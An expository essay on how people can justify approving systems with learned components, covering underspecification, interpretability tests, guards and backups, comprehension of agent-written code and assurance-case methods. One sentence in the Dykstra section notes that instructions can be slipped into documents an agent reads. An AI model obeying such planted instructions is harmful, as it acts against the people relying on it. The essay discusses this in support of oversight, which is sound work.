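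The study has other limits. Each combination had only three to five runs in the main experiment, and three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29 per cent. Four of the five devices were simulated and close to textbook examples that the language models may have partly memorised. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a real client would send a poor model back.

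### Underspecification in machine learning

Machine learning researchers had met the same problem with trained networks. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of one language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random choices made during training. All of them scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. But their scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where neither sentence follows from the other.

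D'Amour and colleagues gave the problem its usual name in a 2020 preprint, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently in other conditions. One of their examples was software that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. Versions that matched on the ordinary test data differed much more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training set. In *Predicting Is Not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained sets of models under a constraint that forced them to differ, to reveal alternatives that normal training leaves hidden. The drive train example applies the same idea to models that people are meant to read, where the candidates contain different physics.

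The manufacturer of the camera component could check cheaply for underspecification by training the network five times with different random choices, confirming that each version makes about 50 bad estimates in 5,000, and then running all five on simulated taxiways with paler paint. If the versions disagree, the test score did not determine how the network would respond to paler paint. If they agree, the official still cannot conclude that they follow the paint, because all five may follow the lights.

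### Looking for the mechanism inside a network

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to use a network's weights and internal values to work out what procedure it carries out. A network is easier to investigate than a motor in one respect, because Woodward's ideal intervention takes almost no effort. An engineer can set any internal number to any value, leave the rest alone and run the network again.

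*Causal abstraction* turns this into a test. The analyst proposes a simple algorithm and asks whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm would. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task with four items, in which the answer is "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. A natural algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then checks whether the two results agree. To test it, the analyst runs the network on two inputs:

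| Input | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A B C | Yes | No | No |
| D E F F | No | Yes | No |

She then runs the network on A A B C again, but replaces the internal values that supposedly record the first comparison. The new values come from the network's run on D E F F. This swap is called an *interchange intervention*. If the algorithm is right, the network now has "no" for both comparisons and should answer "yes", although it answered "no" to each input on its own. The algorithm's score is the share of such swaps that come out as predicted.

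It is hard to tell which internal values record the first comparison. They may be spread over many neurons, so analysts train a function, called an *alignment map*, that rearranges a layer's values into new variables, and then swap one of those variables. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. In effect, the map itself can carry out the algorithm. In their experiments, complicated maps gave perfect scores even on untrained language models with random weights. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. The experiments, however, scored the maps on examples held back from training.

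Most analysts therefore allow only simple maps, such as rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that these can mislead too. Imagine a language model with an internal value n that makes the next verb singular when negative and plural when positive. It also has a value g that records whether the subject is a man (−3) or a woman (+3), but nothing in the model uses g. The analyst's map replaces the two values with their sum and their difference. A sentence about one man has g = −3 and n = −1, so the sum is −4 and the difference is −2. For a sentence about one woman, the sum is 2. If the analyst puts that sum into the man's sentence and leaves the difference alone, the new n is

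(2 − (−2)) / 2 = 2,

and the verb becomes plural. The swap makes it look as if the model chooses the verb by gender, when the map has merely carried a signal from an idle value to an active one. The paper reports finding such features with linear maps in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

Even without misleading maps, the tests may fail to pick out a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to answer 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and answer 1 if either holds.

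The network was small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers found 85 parts of it, or *circuits*, that gave the right answers on their own. On average, each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. Starting from two candidate algorithms, the researchers found 159 ways of locating those algorithms in the network with a perfect interchange score. Larger networks had more explanations, and networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. These are toy networks, but nobody has shown that the problem disappears at larger scale. A perfect score can also be uninformative, because any circuit is a faithful interpretation of itself, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) remarks.

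Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that explanations needn't be unique if they predict behaviour and help people control it. That standard is reasonable for an acceptance decision if the explanations make the same prediction about the change in question. If every surviving explanation of the camera network implies that paler paint will raise its errors, the official doesn't have to choose between them. But if the manufacturer wants to delete a tenth of the weights, explanations that place the same step in different neurons will differ on which weights the network can spare, and the official needs an experiment that tells them apart.

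### Proofs built from explanations

A proof can use an explanation without assuming that it is the only one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small networks, each with about 8,300 weights, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can establish each network's exact accuracy by trying them all. This is not possible for larger networks, and the researchers wanted a method that needs less computation.

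When they examined the networks, they found that each gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies whatever has the most weight. The order of the numbers barely matters. A proof can use these facts to check a small set of representative cases and assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out:

| Method | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy proved, on average |
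|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's division into parts | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proved figures fall because the explanation isn't complete. The parts of the network it leaves unexplained do little harm in practice, but the proof has to assume they always combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues identify the accumulation of these unexplained parts as a main obstacle, and more of them can accumulate in a network with many layers.

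A poor explanation gives a weak bound, but the bound is still valid because the computer calculates it from the actual weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way of grading explanations from any source. Wu and colleagues (2024) used it this way in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, for small networks trained on an algebraic operation. With their own explanation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks, but they could get no useful bound from earlier published explanations alone.

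Such proofs concern average accuracy over a stated set of inputs, for one fixed set of weights, and so far they work only for very small networks. *AlgZoo*, a collection of test cases from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains networks of 8 to 1,408 parameters, chosen because they are hard to explain completely. According to a third party's summary, the largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. A network that processes camera images is far larger.

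### Writing the causes into the requirements

Engineers who can't extract a causal account from a network can still write down what they know about cause and effect in its environment, and use this to decide how to train and test it. Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, tried this with Siemens engineers on a device that detects cooling faults in electric motors. The device measures temperature, magnetic flux and vibration, and a learned component decides whether to raise an alarm.

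In three workshops, the group drew a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A cooling failure raises the motor's temperature and changes its electrical resistance, which alters the magnetic flux. A broken fan blade can cause a cooling failure and also makes the motor vibrate, so vibration and cooling failure will tend to occur together in the data even though vibration doesn't cause the failure. A network trained on such data might learn to treat vibration as the sign of a cooling failure. It would then raise false alarms when something else shook the motor, and it might miss a failure caused by a blocked air inlet.

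The group derived requirements from the graph. The training data must include mechanical faults that cause vibration without a cooling failure, and the component must not report a fault from vibration alone. Room temperature also affects the sensor, which sits on the outside of the motor, so the data must cover faults at different room temperatures.

The graph also implies that some quantities should be unrelated, and the operator can monitor whether they remain so. Vibration, for example, should not depend on room temperature. If the two begin to move together in service, the graph no longer describes the place where the motor is running, and the operator has a reason to doubt the evidence behind the approval. The graph further implies that the component's answer should be independent of room temperature once the three sensor readings are fixed. Any component that receives only those readings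 satisfies this condition automatically, however bad it is. Heyn and colleagues propose a much more informative test in connection with this condition, which is to create faults in rooms at different temperatures and compare the detection rates.

The paper sets out a vision with one demonstration, and it doesn't report whether a detector trained to these requirements did better. The graph also describes the motor and its surroundings, so it can be right even if the network has learned something else. For the taxiway, an engineer might draw arrows from the position of the line to the paint and the lights, since the airport installed the lights along the line. She would then require training pictures with the lights off, covered or out of place. Those pictures would make it harder for the network to rely on the lights, but she would still have to test whether it does.

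## How much people must understand

The official might approve the aircraft even if nobody can find out how the camera network locates the line, provided that something else stops the aircraft when the network is badly wrong. She would then have to understand that other part, and either follow the argument that it is enough or sign on trust. How far engineers must understand the learned component is therefore a separate question from how far the person who accepts the system must understand the case for it. The manufacturer's engineers might one day be able to explain every weight in the network while the official signs a file she can't follow.

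### The argument for trusting the network as little as possible

Bloomfield and Rushby answer the first question with an argument from traditional safety engineering:

1. For the most serious failures, testing alone can't give enough confidence.
2. The rest has to come from thorough knowledge of the design: how the system works, how it could do harm, and what prevents the harm.
3. Nobody has that knowledge of a learned component, because training sets its weights by experiment on a limited set of examples.
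4. Designers should therefore rely on the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that people do understand.

They call this the *dependability perspective* and its rival the *trustworthiness perspective*, which seeks to assure the learned component itself through careful training, testing, analysis and internal restrictions.

The arithmetic on clean records showed that the first step holds for aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours. It is weak for less demanding claims, such as the head of billing's 1 in 1,000. Whether it holds for the official depends on what a stray aircraft might hit. She could settle for a failure rate that trials can demonstrate if the worst outcome is a wheel on the grass, but not if it is a collision with a full airliner on the next taxiway.

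*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. The verification methods are "quite elementary", mainly code reviews, automatic code analysis, and testing. Software-related accidents came from requirements that missed a hazard. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, for example, software pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor, a possibility the designers had not dealt with.

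The record fits the claim that knowledge of the design makes software safe but can't prove it, since airliners also have duplicate parts, trained pilots and a system for reporting every incident. The record also suggests that the dangerous gaps were in people's understanding of the hazards and the surroundings. An engineer who could explain every weight in the camera network would still have to ask what happens when ice covers the lens. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar complaint about the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, which they say covers only three of the eight steps of the traditional process and omits hazard analysis.

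The third step describes present methods, and Bloomfield and Rushby say only that the necessary understanding is "currently infeasible". Researchers have linked some concepts to particular groups of artificial neurons, but proofs built on such explanations still work only for very small networks. With the water company's program, only the reasons behind the code are missing. Engineers have long had this problem with bought-in software of uncertain origin, and Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy for learned components closely resembles how engineers handled that software.

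### What a guard lets the official ignore

A *guard* is a simpler, separately assured component that checks or limits what the learned one does. Suppose the manufacturer adds a satellite receiver and a surveyed map of the centreline, and a conventional program that brakes when the aircraft is too far from the line. To keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres, the guard has to brake well before then. Say the receiver can be 0.3 metres out, and the aircraft is moving at 5 metres per second, 5 degrees away from the line. The guard takes 0.2 seconds to react, during which the aircraft covers 1 metre, and the brakes need another 5 metres. If the aircraft keeps straight on, it drifts sideways by

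6 × sin 5° ≈ 0.52 metres,

so the guard must brake once the measured distance reaches

1.5 − 0.3 − 0.52 = 0.68 metres.

This calculation does not depend on the network, so it remains correct if the manufacturer retrains the network every month, or if the network follows the lights and ignores the paint. The official needs a theory of the receiver, the map, the brakes and the tyres' grip, all of which engineers can measure. The theory still has a limited scope. At 10 degrees the drift is 1.04 metres, and the guard would have to brake at 0.16 metres. That is less than the receiver's error, so the aircraft could hardly move.

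The official still needs to know how often the network will set off the guard. If the network's estimate remains off by half a metre, the aircraft will settle half a metre from the line, the receiver may report 0.8 metres, and the guard will brake. Stopping this way is a nuisance on a quiet taxiway, but it can be dangerous halfway across a runway. Trials can measure how often such stops happen, so a weak theory of the network may be enough here.

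Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that must stay inside a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system detects when the drone is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system takes over. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track instead of a lane among other traffic.

The water company could also have a guard, a short program that compares a customer's bills before and after each payment and rejects any result that changes a disputed bill. The hired programmer could explain every line of it to the head of billing. But the guard would read disputes from the database, and the clerk who took the customer's call recorded the dispute on paper, so the guard would miss it.

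### Where the guard gets its picture of the world

The clerk's note is a small example of what Bloomfield and Rushby regard as the hardest problem. A guard checks an action against information about the surroundings, and the check is only as reliable as that information. The satellite guard has good information about the centreline but none about a baggage truck parked across it. To brake for the truck, the guard would need to detect it, which in practice often requires learned perception.

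Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) that engineers can give a self-driving car a highly assured guard, which tests each proposed move against a model of the road before the car makes it. But the car's perception system builds that model, so if the system misses a pedestrian, she is missing from both the plan and the check on the plan.

The car that killed Elaine Herzberg detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its software first classified her as a vehicle, based on radar. Less than half a second later, it reclassified her as "other", based on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It then returned to "vehicle", alternated between the two for about a second, and switched to "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again in the last 2.6 seconds. Because of these changes, the software never correctly predicted where she was heading. A guard that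 relied on the same model would have received a detected object but no predicted path that crossed the car's.

One option is a simple guard that doesn't need learned perception, such as radar that triggers emergency braking. US rules will require automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks by September 2029, but the American Automobile Association tested current systems and found them somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at junctions. Hard braking can also cause accidents.

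Layers can make such a crude backup more tolerable. Nuclear power stations typically have an ordinary control system, a second system that steps in to keep the plant within safe limits, and a shutdown system for when both have failed. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to a car whose main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would treat the object as an obstruction and stop the car violently. A middle layer, with its own learned perception, might have changed lanes "just in case" some seconds earlier. The middle layer only has to reduce how often the emergency brake acts, which ordinary driving can test, so nobody has to prove that the layer is safe.

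The safety argument still depends on the backup. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements of learned parts and guards, and the ones they count as assured all include a conventionally engineered backup. In one variant, several narrow backups each cover one situation, such as slow traffic or an open motorway, and a selector switches between them. The selector has to recognise the situation, and they suggest that learned perception might be trustworthy enough for this simple task, so their argument still relies on some trust in a learned component. Guards don't remove the need for a theory of perception where no simple sensor gives an adequate picture, as at a busy junction.

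### Assurance for the learned part itself

The best argument for the trustworthiness perspective is that if learned perception can't be kept out of the guard, somebody has to establish how good it is. Several research groups propose adapting the traditional process by listing the hazards first and then collecting training data that cover each one. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) goes further and treats trustworthiness as a property that engineers build into an AI agent at specific points between perception and action. It sets out a ten-point workflow for assurance and covers power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. It also calls for validation against real incidents as well as benchmarks, which is the kind of evidence a sceptic would ask for.

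Bloomfield and Rushby object that proofs of a network's stability under small changes to a picture so far cover only fairly simple systems and don't establish accuracy. Their *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) concludes that engineers should pursue the safe use of AI instead of safe AI, which overstates the choice between them. Waymo's cars use learned perception throughout, and their driving record supports a claim about serious crashes, though not yet one about the rarest deaths. Elsewhere Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of designs that give more or less credit to the learned part.

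The official can judge how much she must understand by supposing that the network is much worse than its test score suggests and working out what would happen. If the satellite guard is in place, aircraft will stop more often and the airport will complain. Aircraft will leave the taxiway if there is no guard, so in that case she needs far stronger reasons to trust the network.

Some people who use generative AI at work already rely on outside checks. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one respondent, whose firm modernises business software, said "I don't trust AI at all". He relied instead on risk assessment, quality gates and validation by people. A person who validates a system needs an accurate understanding of it.

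### Naur's claim that the theory lives in the programmers

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Peter Naur argued that people can't get an understanding of a program from documents alone. He held that programmers mainly produce a theory in their own heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

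Naur listed three abilities that the theory gives a programmer:

- She can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, and how each relevant thing in the world appears in the program.
- She can say why each part of the program is the way it is.
- She can respond to a demand for change by seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does.

At the water company, these abilities are split between people or missing. The head of billing knows about disputes but can't find where the code handles them. The hired programmer can follow the code but doesn't know why the agent sorted bills by date.

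Naur's main evidence came from a compiler that one group had written and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the annotated code, full documentation and the first group's advice, but in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length. The first group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it ineffective.

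His other case was a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who installed it had worked with it since its design, and they diagnosed faults almost entirely from their own knowledge and the annotated code. The customers' programmers had the documentation and full guidance but regularly got stuck.

Naur's reason was that people apply a theory by recognizing similarities. Someone who understands Newton's mechanics sees that it applies to both pendulums and planets, but nobody can write down complete criteria for such similarities, any more than for the likeness of two faces or tunes. He concluded that rebuilding a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He called a program dead once the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it still runs and gives useful results, and thought a new team should usually write a fresh one. By his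 definition, the water company is about to buy a dead program, unless the agent that wrote it counts as having held its theory.

Two cases from experience can't prove that anything is strictly impossible, and the second group did produce the compiler it wanted, with help. The argument from similarity is also weaker than it was in 1985. Software now recognises faces and tunes without anyone having stated the criteria, so knowledge can exist outside people's heads even when nobody can put it into rules.

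Naur was also concerned with open-ended change, whereas an acceptance decision covers a stated purpose and stated conditions. A written account can contain the answers to a limited list of questions about that purpose and those conditions. His claim is strongest when a change raises a question outside that list, as when a new law on disputed debts is passed and somebody has to judge which parts of the program it affects.

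### Whether documents or agents can carry it

Buyers of complex products have relied on documents for decades. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) points out that evaluation schemes such as the Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computer products, give buyers structured evidence from third parties in place of an understanding that no buyer could achieve alone. This works when the buyer wants to use the product and the supplier will maintain it, but the coding agent's customer has no such supplier.

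The programmer Sean Goedecke thinks that agents can build theories in Naur's sense. In his undated essay *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, he notes that an agent's log is full of hypotheses about how a system works, attempts to confirm them, and revisions. He refuses to believe that anything could debug a million lines of code without doing this. But he allows that an agent's successful changes might come from theories that are only locally good enough, or that resemble ones in its training data.

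Goedecke thinks the larger problem is that agents can't keep their theories between runs. Each new run starts from the code and whatever notes exist, a position Naur thought nearly hopeless for people. If the head of billing asks an agent next month why the program credits the oldest bill first, the answer will come from a new reading of the code. The agent may accurately describe what the program does, but it can't recover a reason that nobody recorded.

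Goedecke says that his theory of a system is less detailed than when he wrote every line, but that he needs it all the time. After a quick look, he rejects about 80 per cent of what his agents produce. He studies the rest and uses about half of it, or 10 per cent of the total. These are one programmer's estimates of his own habits, but they show why the head of billing is badly placed to supervise an agent. She has no theory of the program, so she could not tell which 90 per cent to reject.

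### What people understand of AI-assisted work

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how well people understand the code they produce. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that Wyrich and colleagues mapped 95 experiments on code comprehension, none of which tested participants on code they had written themselves. It also describes a newer experiment by Balepur and colleagues, in which 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The students with the agent scored substantially lower on questions about what their code contained and what it was for. Both groups had AI help, so the experiment compares two ways of working with AI, and students with a chatbot generally have to assemble the code themselves.

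*Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) studied people who added features to an existing program with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. Copilot improved their performance on the tasks but not their understanding of the program, as measured by any type of comprehension question. One participant passed all 13 tests but scored 5 out of 13 on comprehension. The participant described the work as essentially copying and pasting Copilot's first solution, which was correct.

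AI can also help people understand code. The *Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants for Code Comprehension* (2025) includes a test of Ivie, a tool that attaches short explanations to code an AI system has just written. Programmers answered 90.2 per cent of comprehension questions correctly with Ivie, compared with 65.0 per cent with an ordinary chatbot in the editor. In a study of another tool, assessors judged 95 per cent of the generated explanations accurate, but someone who reads only the explanation can't tell whether it is accurate.

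None of these experiments tested someone who was about to approve a system, so they provide little evidence about how officials decide. But they do undermine the common assumption that engineers who wrote a guard with an agent can explain it if it passes its tests. The official should therefore ask the manufacturer's engineers to explain theirs.

Bloomfield uses the term *epistemic debt* for what builds up when a program can do more and more while the people responsible for it understand no more than before. They may not notice, because people tend to believe they understand a complicated thing until somebody asks them to explain it step by step. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth.

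### When AI writes the safety case

The same debt can build up in the argument for approval. The safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, so it is tempting to have a language model write or check it. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Graydon and Lehman, who work on safety-critical avionics at NASA, asked whether language models are fit for either job. They had noticed growing enthusiasm among people concerned with certification, including a statement in the US Federal Aviation Administration's AI roadmap that software could generate certification documents automatically, and wanted to know whether any science supported it. According to Bloomfield, they argue that the case for using the models lacks a rationale. This doesn't show that the models write bad arguments,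 but it leaves the burden of proof with those who want to use them.

A good rationale would have to settle whether the struggle of writing an assurance case helps people or only hinders them. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) distinguishes producing good cases *because of* the struggle from producing them *despite* it. If the struggle is only an obstacle, a machine that removes it is purely helpful. But if engineers find the hazards by struggling to write the argument, a machine that writes it for them may produce a better document and leave them understanding less. An experiment could compare a team that writes a case with a team that reviews a generated one by asking both what a change to the system would invalidate. The result might well differ between routine sections and the hazard analysis.

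In a project for DARPA, the US defence research agency, Bloomfield and his colleagues built a tool that uses logic, rather than a language model, to assemble safety cases from reusable *theories*. A theory in this sense is a general pattern of argument, such as "if every hazard has a guard, and every guard meets its requirement, then the system is safe". They hope reviewers can check each theory once and leave its many applications to the software.

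Bloomfield worries that checking the theory may be as hard as reviewing the whole case, a problem he calls *theory opacity*. The pattern about guards looks sound, but it fails if two guards share a power supply and one fault disables both. A reviewer who has worked through forty hazards on a particular aircraft might come across the shared supply, but one who sees only the general pattern has to think of it unprompted. Bloomfield also fears that generated cases may be internally consistent but no longer match how the system operates, and that reviewers will argue less over a finished text than over one they are still building.

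### Making the decider show what she understands

Bloomfield's remedy is to require two linked records of the understanding behind a decision. An *Understanding Basis* is a structured argument that the available understanding is sufficient for one decision. It sets out the evidence, the assumptions, the remaining doubts, and what would force a revision. It also lists the simplifications and explains why they are harmless for that decision, an idea he takes from Elgin. A *Personal Understanding Statement* is one participant's account of what she understands and why that is enough for her role.

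The head of billing's statement might fit on a page. She could write that the program credits the oldest undisputed bill first, that this depends on clerks marking disputes before the next payment arrives, and that she doesn't know what happens to money left over when only disputed bills remain. Writing down that last point might be enough to stop Monday's launch.

She could also ask an agent to write the page for her. Bloomfield therefore suggests testing the person as well. Reviewers might receive a plausible argument with a deliberate flaw, retell a formal argument as an ordinary story, or defend their judgment without the automated tools. He uses the term *designed friction* for pauses and prompts that make people work through the reasoning.

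Bloomfield describes the work as preliminary, leaves trials for later, and offers no evidence that officials who write such statements make better decisions. The statements could become another form that people copy from the last project. The test with a planted flaw seems the most promising part, because an authority could try it cheaply and count how many reviewers find the flaw.

### Partial understanding that somebody answers for

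Dykstra starts from the position that no single person will understand the whole system, and asks what would make partial understanding acceptable. He writes about the security of AI agents, but his six conditions also fit an ordinary purchase:

| Condition | What it could mean for the billing program |
|---|---|
| Stated scope and assumptions | Covers card and bank payments, if clerks mark disputes the same day |
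| Evidence others can inspect | Results on real payments, checked by staff |
| Assigned responsibility | A named manager answers for the marking of disputes |
| Visible unknowns | Nobody has tested refunds |
| Ability to act | Staff can reverse a payment and switch the program off |
| Upkeep over time | A change to the database triggers a new check |

Different people need to understand different parts of the theory. The programmer needs to know what changed in the code and why, a clerk needs to know how to reverse a payment, and a customer needs to know how to challenge one. Dykstra warns against approval by someone who has only a generated summary and an "approve" button. He calls such a person a *liability sink*, someone who takes the blame without being able to judge or prevent anything. He also wants the evidence to come from outside the workflow being judged. If one agent writes the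 program, the tests and the summary of the results, the company has no independent evidence that any of them is correct.

Dykstra argues that relying on an agent differs from relying on a colleague, even if managers have always relied on work they don't understand. A colleague can be held to account for her advice, works at a pace that reviewers can match, and usually says when she is unsure. An outsider would also find it harder to manipulate her than to slip instructions into a document that an agent will read. These differences depend on how a company sets up its agents, so they are reasons to add controls rather than to refuse to delegate.

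He proposes two measurements. *Evidence linkage* measures whether somebody can trace each claim to evidence, assumptions and a responsible person. *Invalidation latency* is the time an organisation takes to notice that an earlier approval no longer applies. The water company could measure invalidation latency by renaming the disputes field in a test copy of its database without warning, then timing how long someone takes to withdraw the claim that the program leaves disputed bills alone.

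Dykstra calls his proposal a framework, not a completed method, and nobody yet knows how to score most of it. He also leaves open who should put the partial understandings together. Suppose the programmer reports that the program skips every bill marked as disputed, and the office manager reports that clerks enter all disputes in the database by Friday. Both are correct, and each is responsible for their own report, but a payment on Wednesday can still go to a bill disputed on Tuesday if no clerk has entered the dispute yet. In an acceptance decision, the head of billing has to compare the two reports, because she answers for the result. She doesn't need to read the code, but she has to understand that the program's behaviour depends on when a clerk marks a dispute, and ask when that happens.

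## What evidence the theory needs, and what approval rules ask for

The office manager tells the head of billing that clerks mark every disputed bill on the day the customer calls. He shows her a database report on last month's 200 disputes, in which the clerk always marked the bill and opened the dispute record on the same day. The report would look almost the same if his claim were false. A clerk who takes a call on Tuesday, notes it on paper and opens the record on Friday also marks the bill on Friday. The telephone log would be more useful, because if clerks were falling behind, it would list calls on days when nobody marked a bill.

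### Evidence that separates a claim from its denial

Suppose the head of billing thinks at first that the claim is as likely to be true as false. Write c for the claim, ¬c for its denial and e for a piece of evidence. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives her new belief as

P(c | e) = P(e | c) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)).

Her belief after seeing the evidence therefore depends on how likely the evidence was in each case. She might estimate the chances like this:

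| | Chance of a good result if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database report | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Telephone log | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 95% |

The *likelihood ratio* is the first chance divided by the second. Ten monthly database reports would raise her belief to 63 per cent if each were independent evidence. But all ten leave out the paper notes in the same way, so her belief should stay close to 51 per cent.

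Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, warn against judging evidence only by how confident people are once they have seen it. If the head of billing had been 99 per cent sure of her clerks beforehand, she would still be 99 per cent sure after reading the report. A rule that accepted any claim held with 95 per cent confidence would then let worthless evidence through. They recommend a *confirmation measure*, which compares the two chances directly. The codebreaker I. J. Good used the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Another popular measure, by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

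(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)).

The measure gives 0.03 for the database report, 0.90 for the telephone log, and a negative number for evidence that counts against the claim. In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby would have engineers estimate the chances only as low, medium or high, because the benefit comes from having to consider the possibility that the claim is false.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an oracle that engineers validated thoroughly against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed slightly since then, the old results don't show how the oracle handles the changed requirements, and Bloomfield and Rushby give the evidence no value unless more is known about the oracle. This is right for the changed requirements but too harsh for the others, so an engineer could reasonably make a separate claim for each group and keep the old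 evidence for the unchanged requirements.

The probability of the evidence is usually harder to estimate if the claim is false than if it is true, because a claim can be false in many ways. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its component fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and its record shows 1,000 uses without a failure. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of such a record is about 0.90. At 1 in 100 it is 0.00004, so the record practically rules that rate out. At 1 in 5,000 it is 0.82, so the record hardly counts against that rate. An official who is told that the evidence is strong should therefore ask which alternatives it is strong evidence against.

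### How Assurance 2.0 builds an argument

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing safety cases. Its arguments contain only five kinds of step, which they call *blocks*:

- *Evidence incorporation* goes from a document or observation to a claim that it directly supports.
- *Concretion* replaces a vague claim with a precise one.
- *Decomposition* splits a claim across parts, hazards or conditions.
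- *Substitution* carries a claim from one thing to another, such as from the tested copy of a program to the installed one.
- *Calculation* works out one value from others.

In many safety cases, the lower claims make the upper one plausible without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, so that the upper claim must be true if the lower ones are. For example, an engineer might argue that a test campaign was sound because the oracle was sound, the procedure was sound, and the team tested the software it will deliver. That conclusion follows only if nothing else can spoil a test campaign. The engineer has to add this as a *side claim* and find evidence for it. If she has none yet, she can mark the gap with a placeholder, which stays in the argument as a reminder.

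Deduction only moves the doubt into the side claim, where a reviewer can find it. A side claim that a list of hazards is complete can be harder to establish than the rest of the argument, and engineers may be tempted to sign it because the deduction depends on it.

Writing this out for each new system would take a long time. Engineers can instead justify a method of analysis, such as statistical testing, in one of the reusable theories described earlier, and refer to that theory in each case. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, adopt the same idea at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. Each case must still show that the theory suits the situation and that the engineers applied it properly.

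The theory of statistical testing shows why both conditions matter. An engineer might enter the evidence as "the system passed 100 tests". But a system that fails one run in ten will also pass 100 tests if the team runs it about 111 times and ignores the failures. The theory requires 100 successes in a row with no other failures, and the same system has only about 3 chances in 100,000 of meeting that requirement. Evidence that meets it counts strongly against a failure rate of one in ten, whereas the engineer's original entry is almost worthless.

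A *defeater* is a reason to doubt some part of the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, an *undermining* defeater is a reason to think evidence is unreliable, and an *undercutting* defeater is a gap in the reasoning from evidence to claim. (Bloomfield and Rushby also use *undercutting* for inadequate evidence.) The engineer can show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system or the case to remove it, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case finished when no credible doubt remains that would change its conclusion, and somebody has examined each remaining doubt and decided what to do about it. They also suggest having a separate team write a *countercase* arguing that the system is unsafe,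 which needs only one good defeater to succeed.

### A case for a level-crossing detector

In an invented example, a detector at a railway level crossing uses a camera and a neural network to report whether anything is on the rails. If it reports an obstacle, a radio signal brakes the approaching train. The railway says the crossing will be safe, which is too vague to test. A concretion block replaces this claim with the requirement that, if a person or vehicle is on the crossing while the train is at least 800 metres away, the train stops in time on all but 1 occasion in 1,000.

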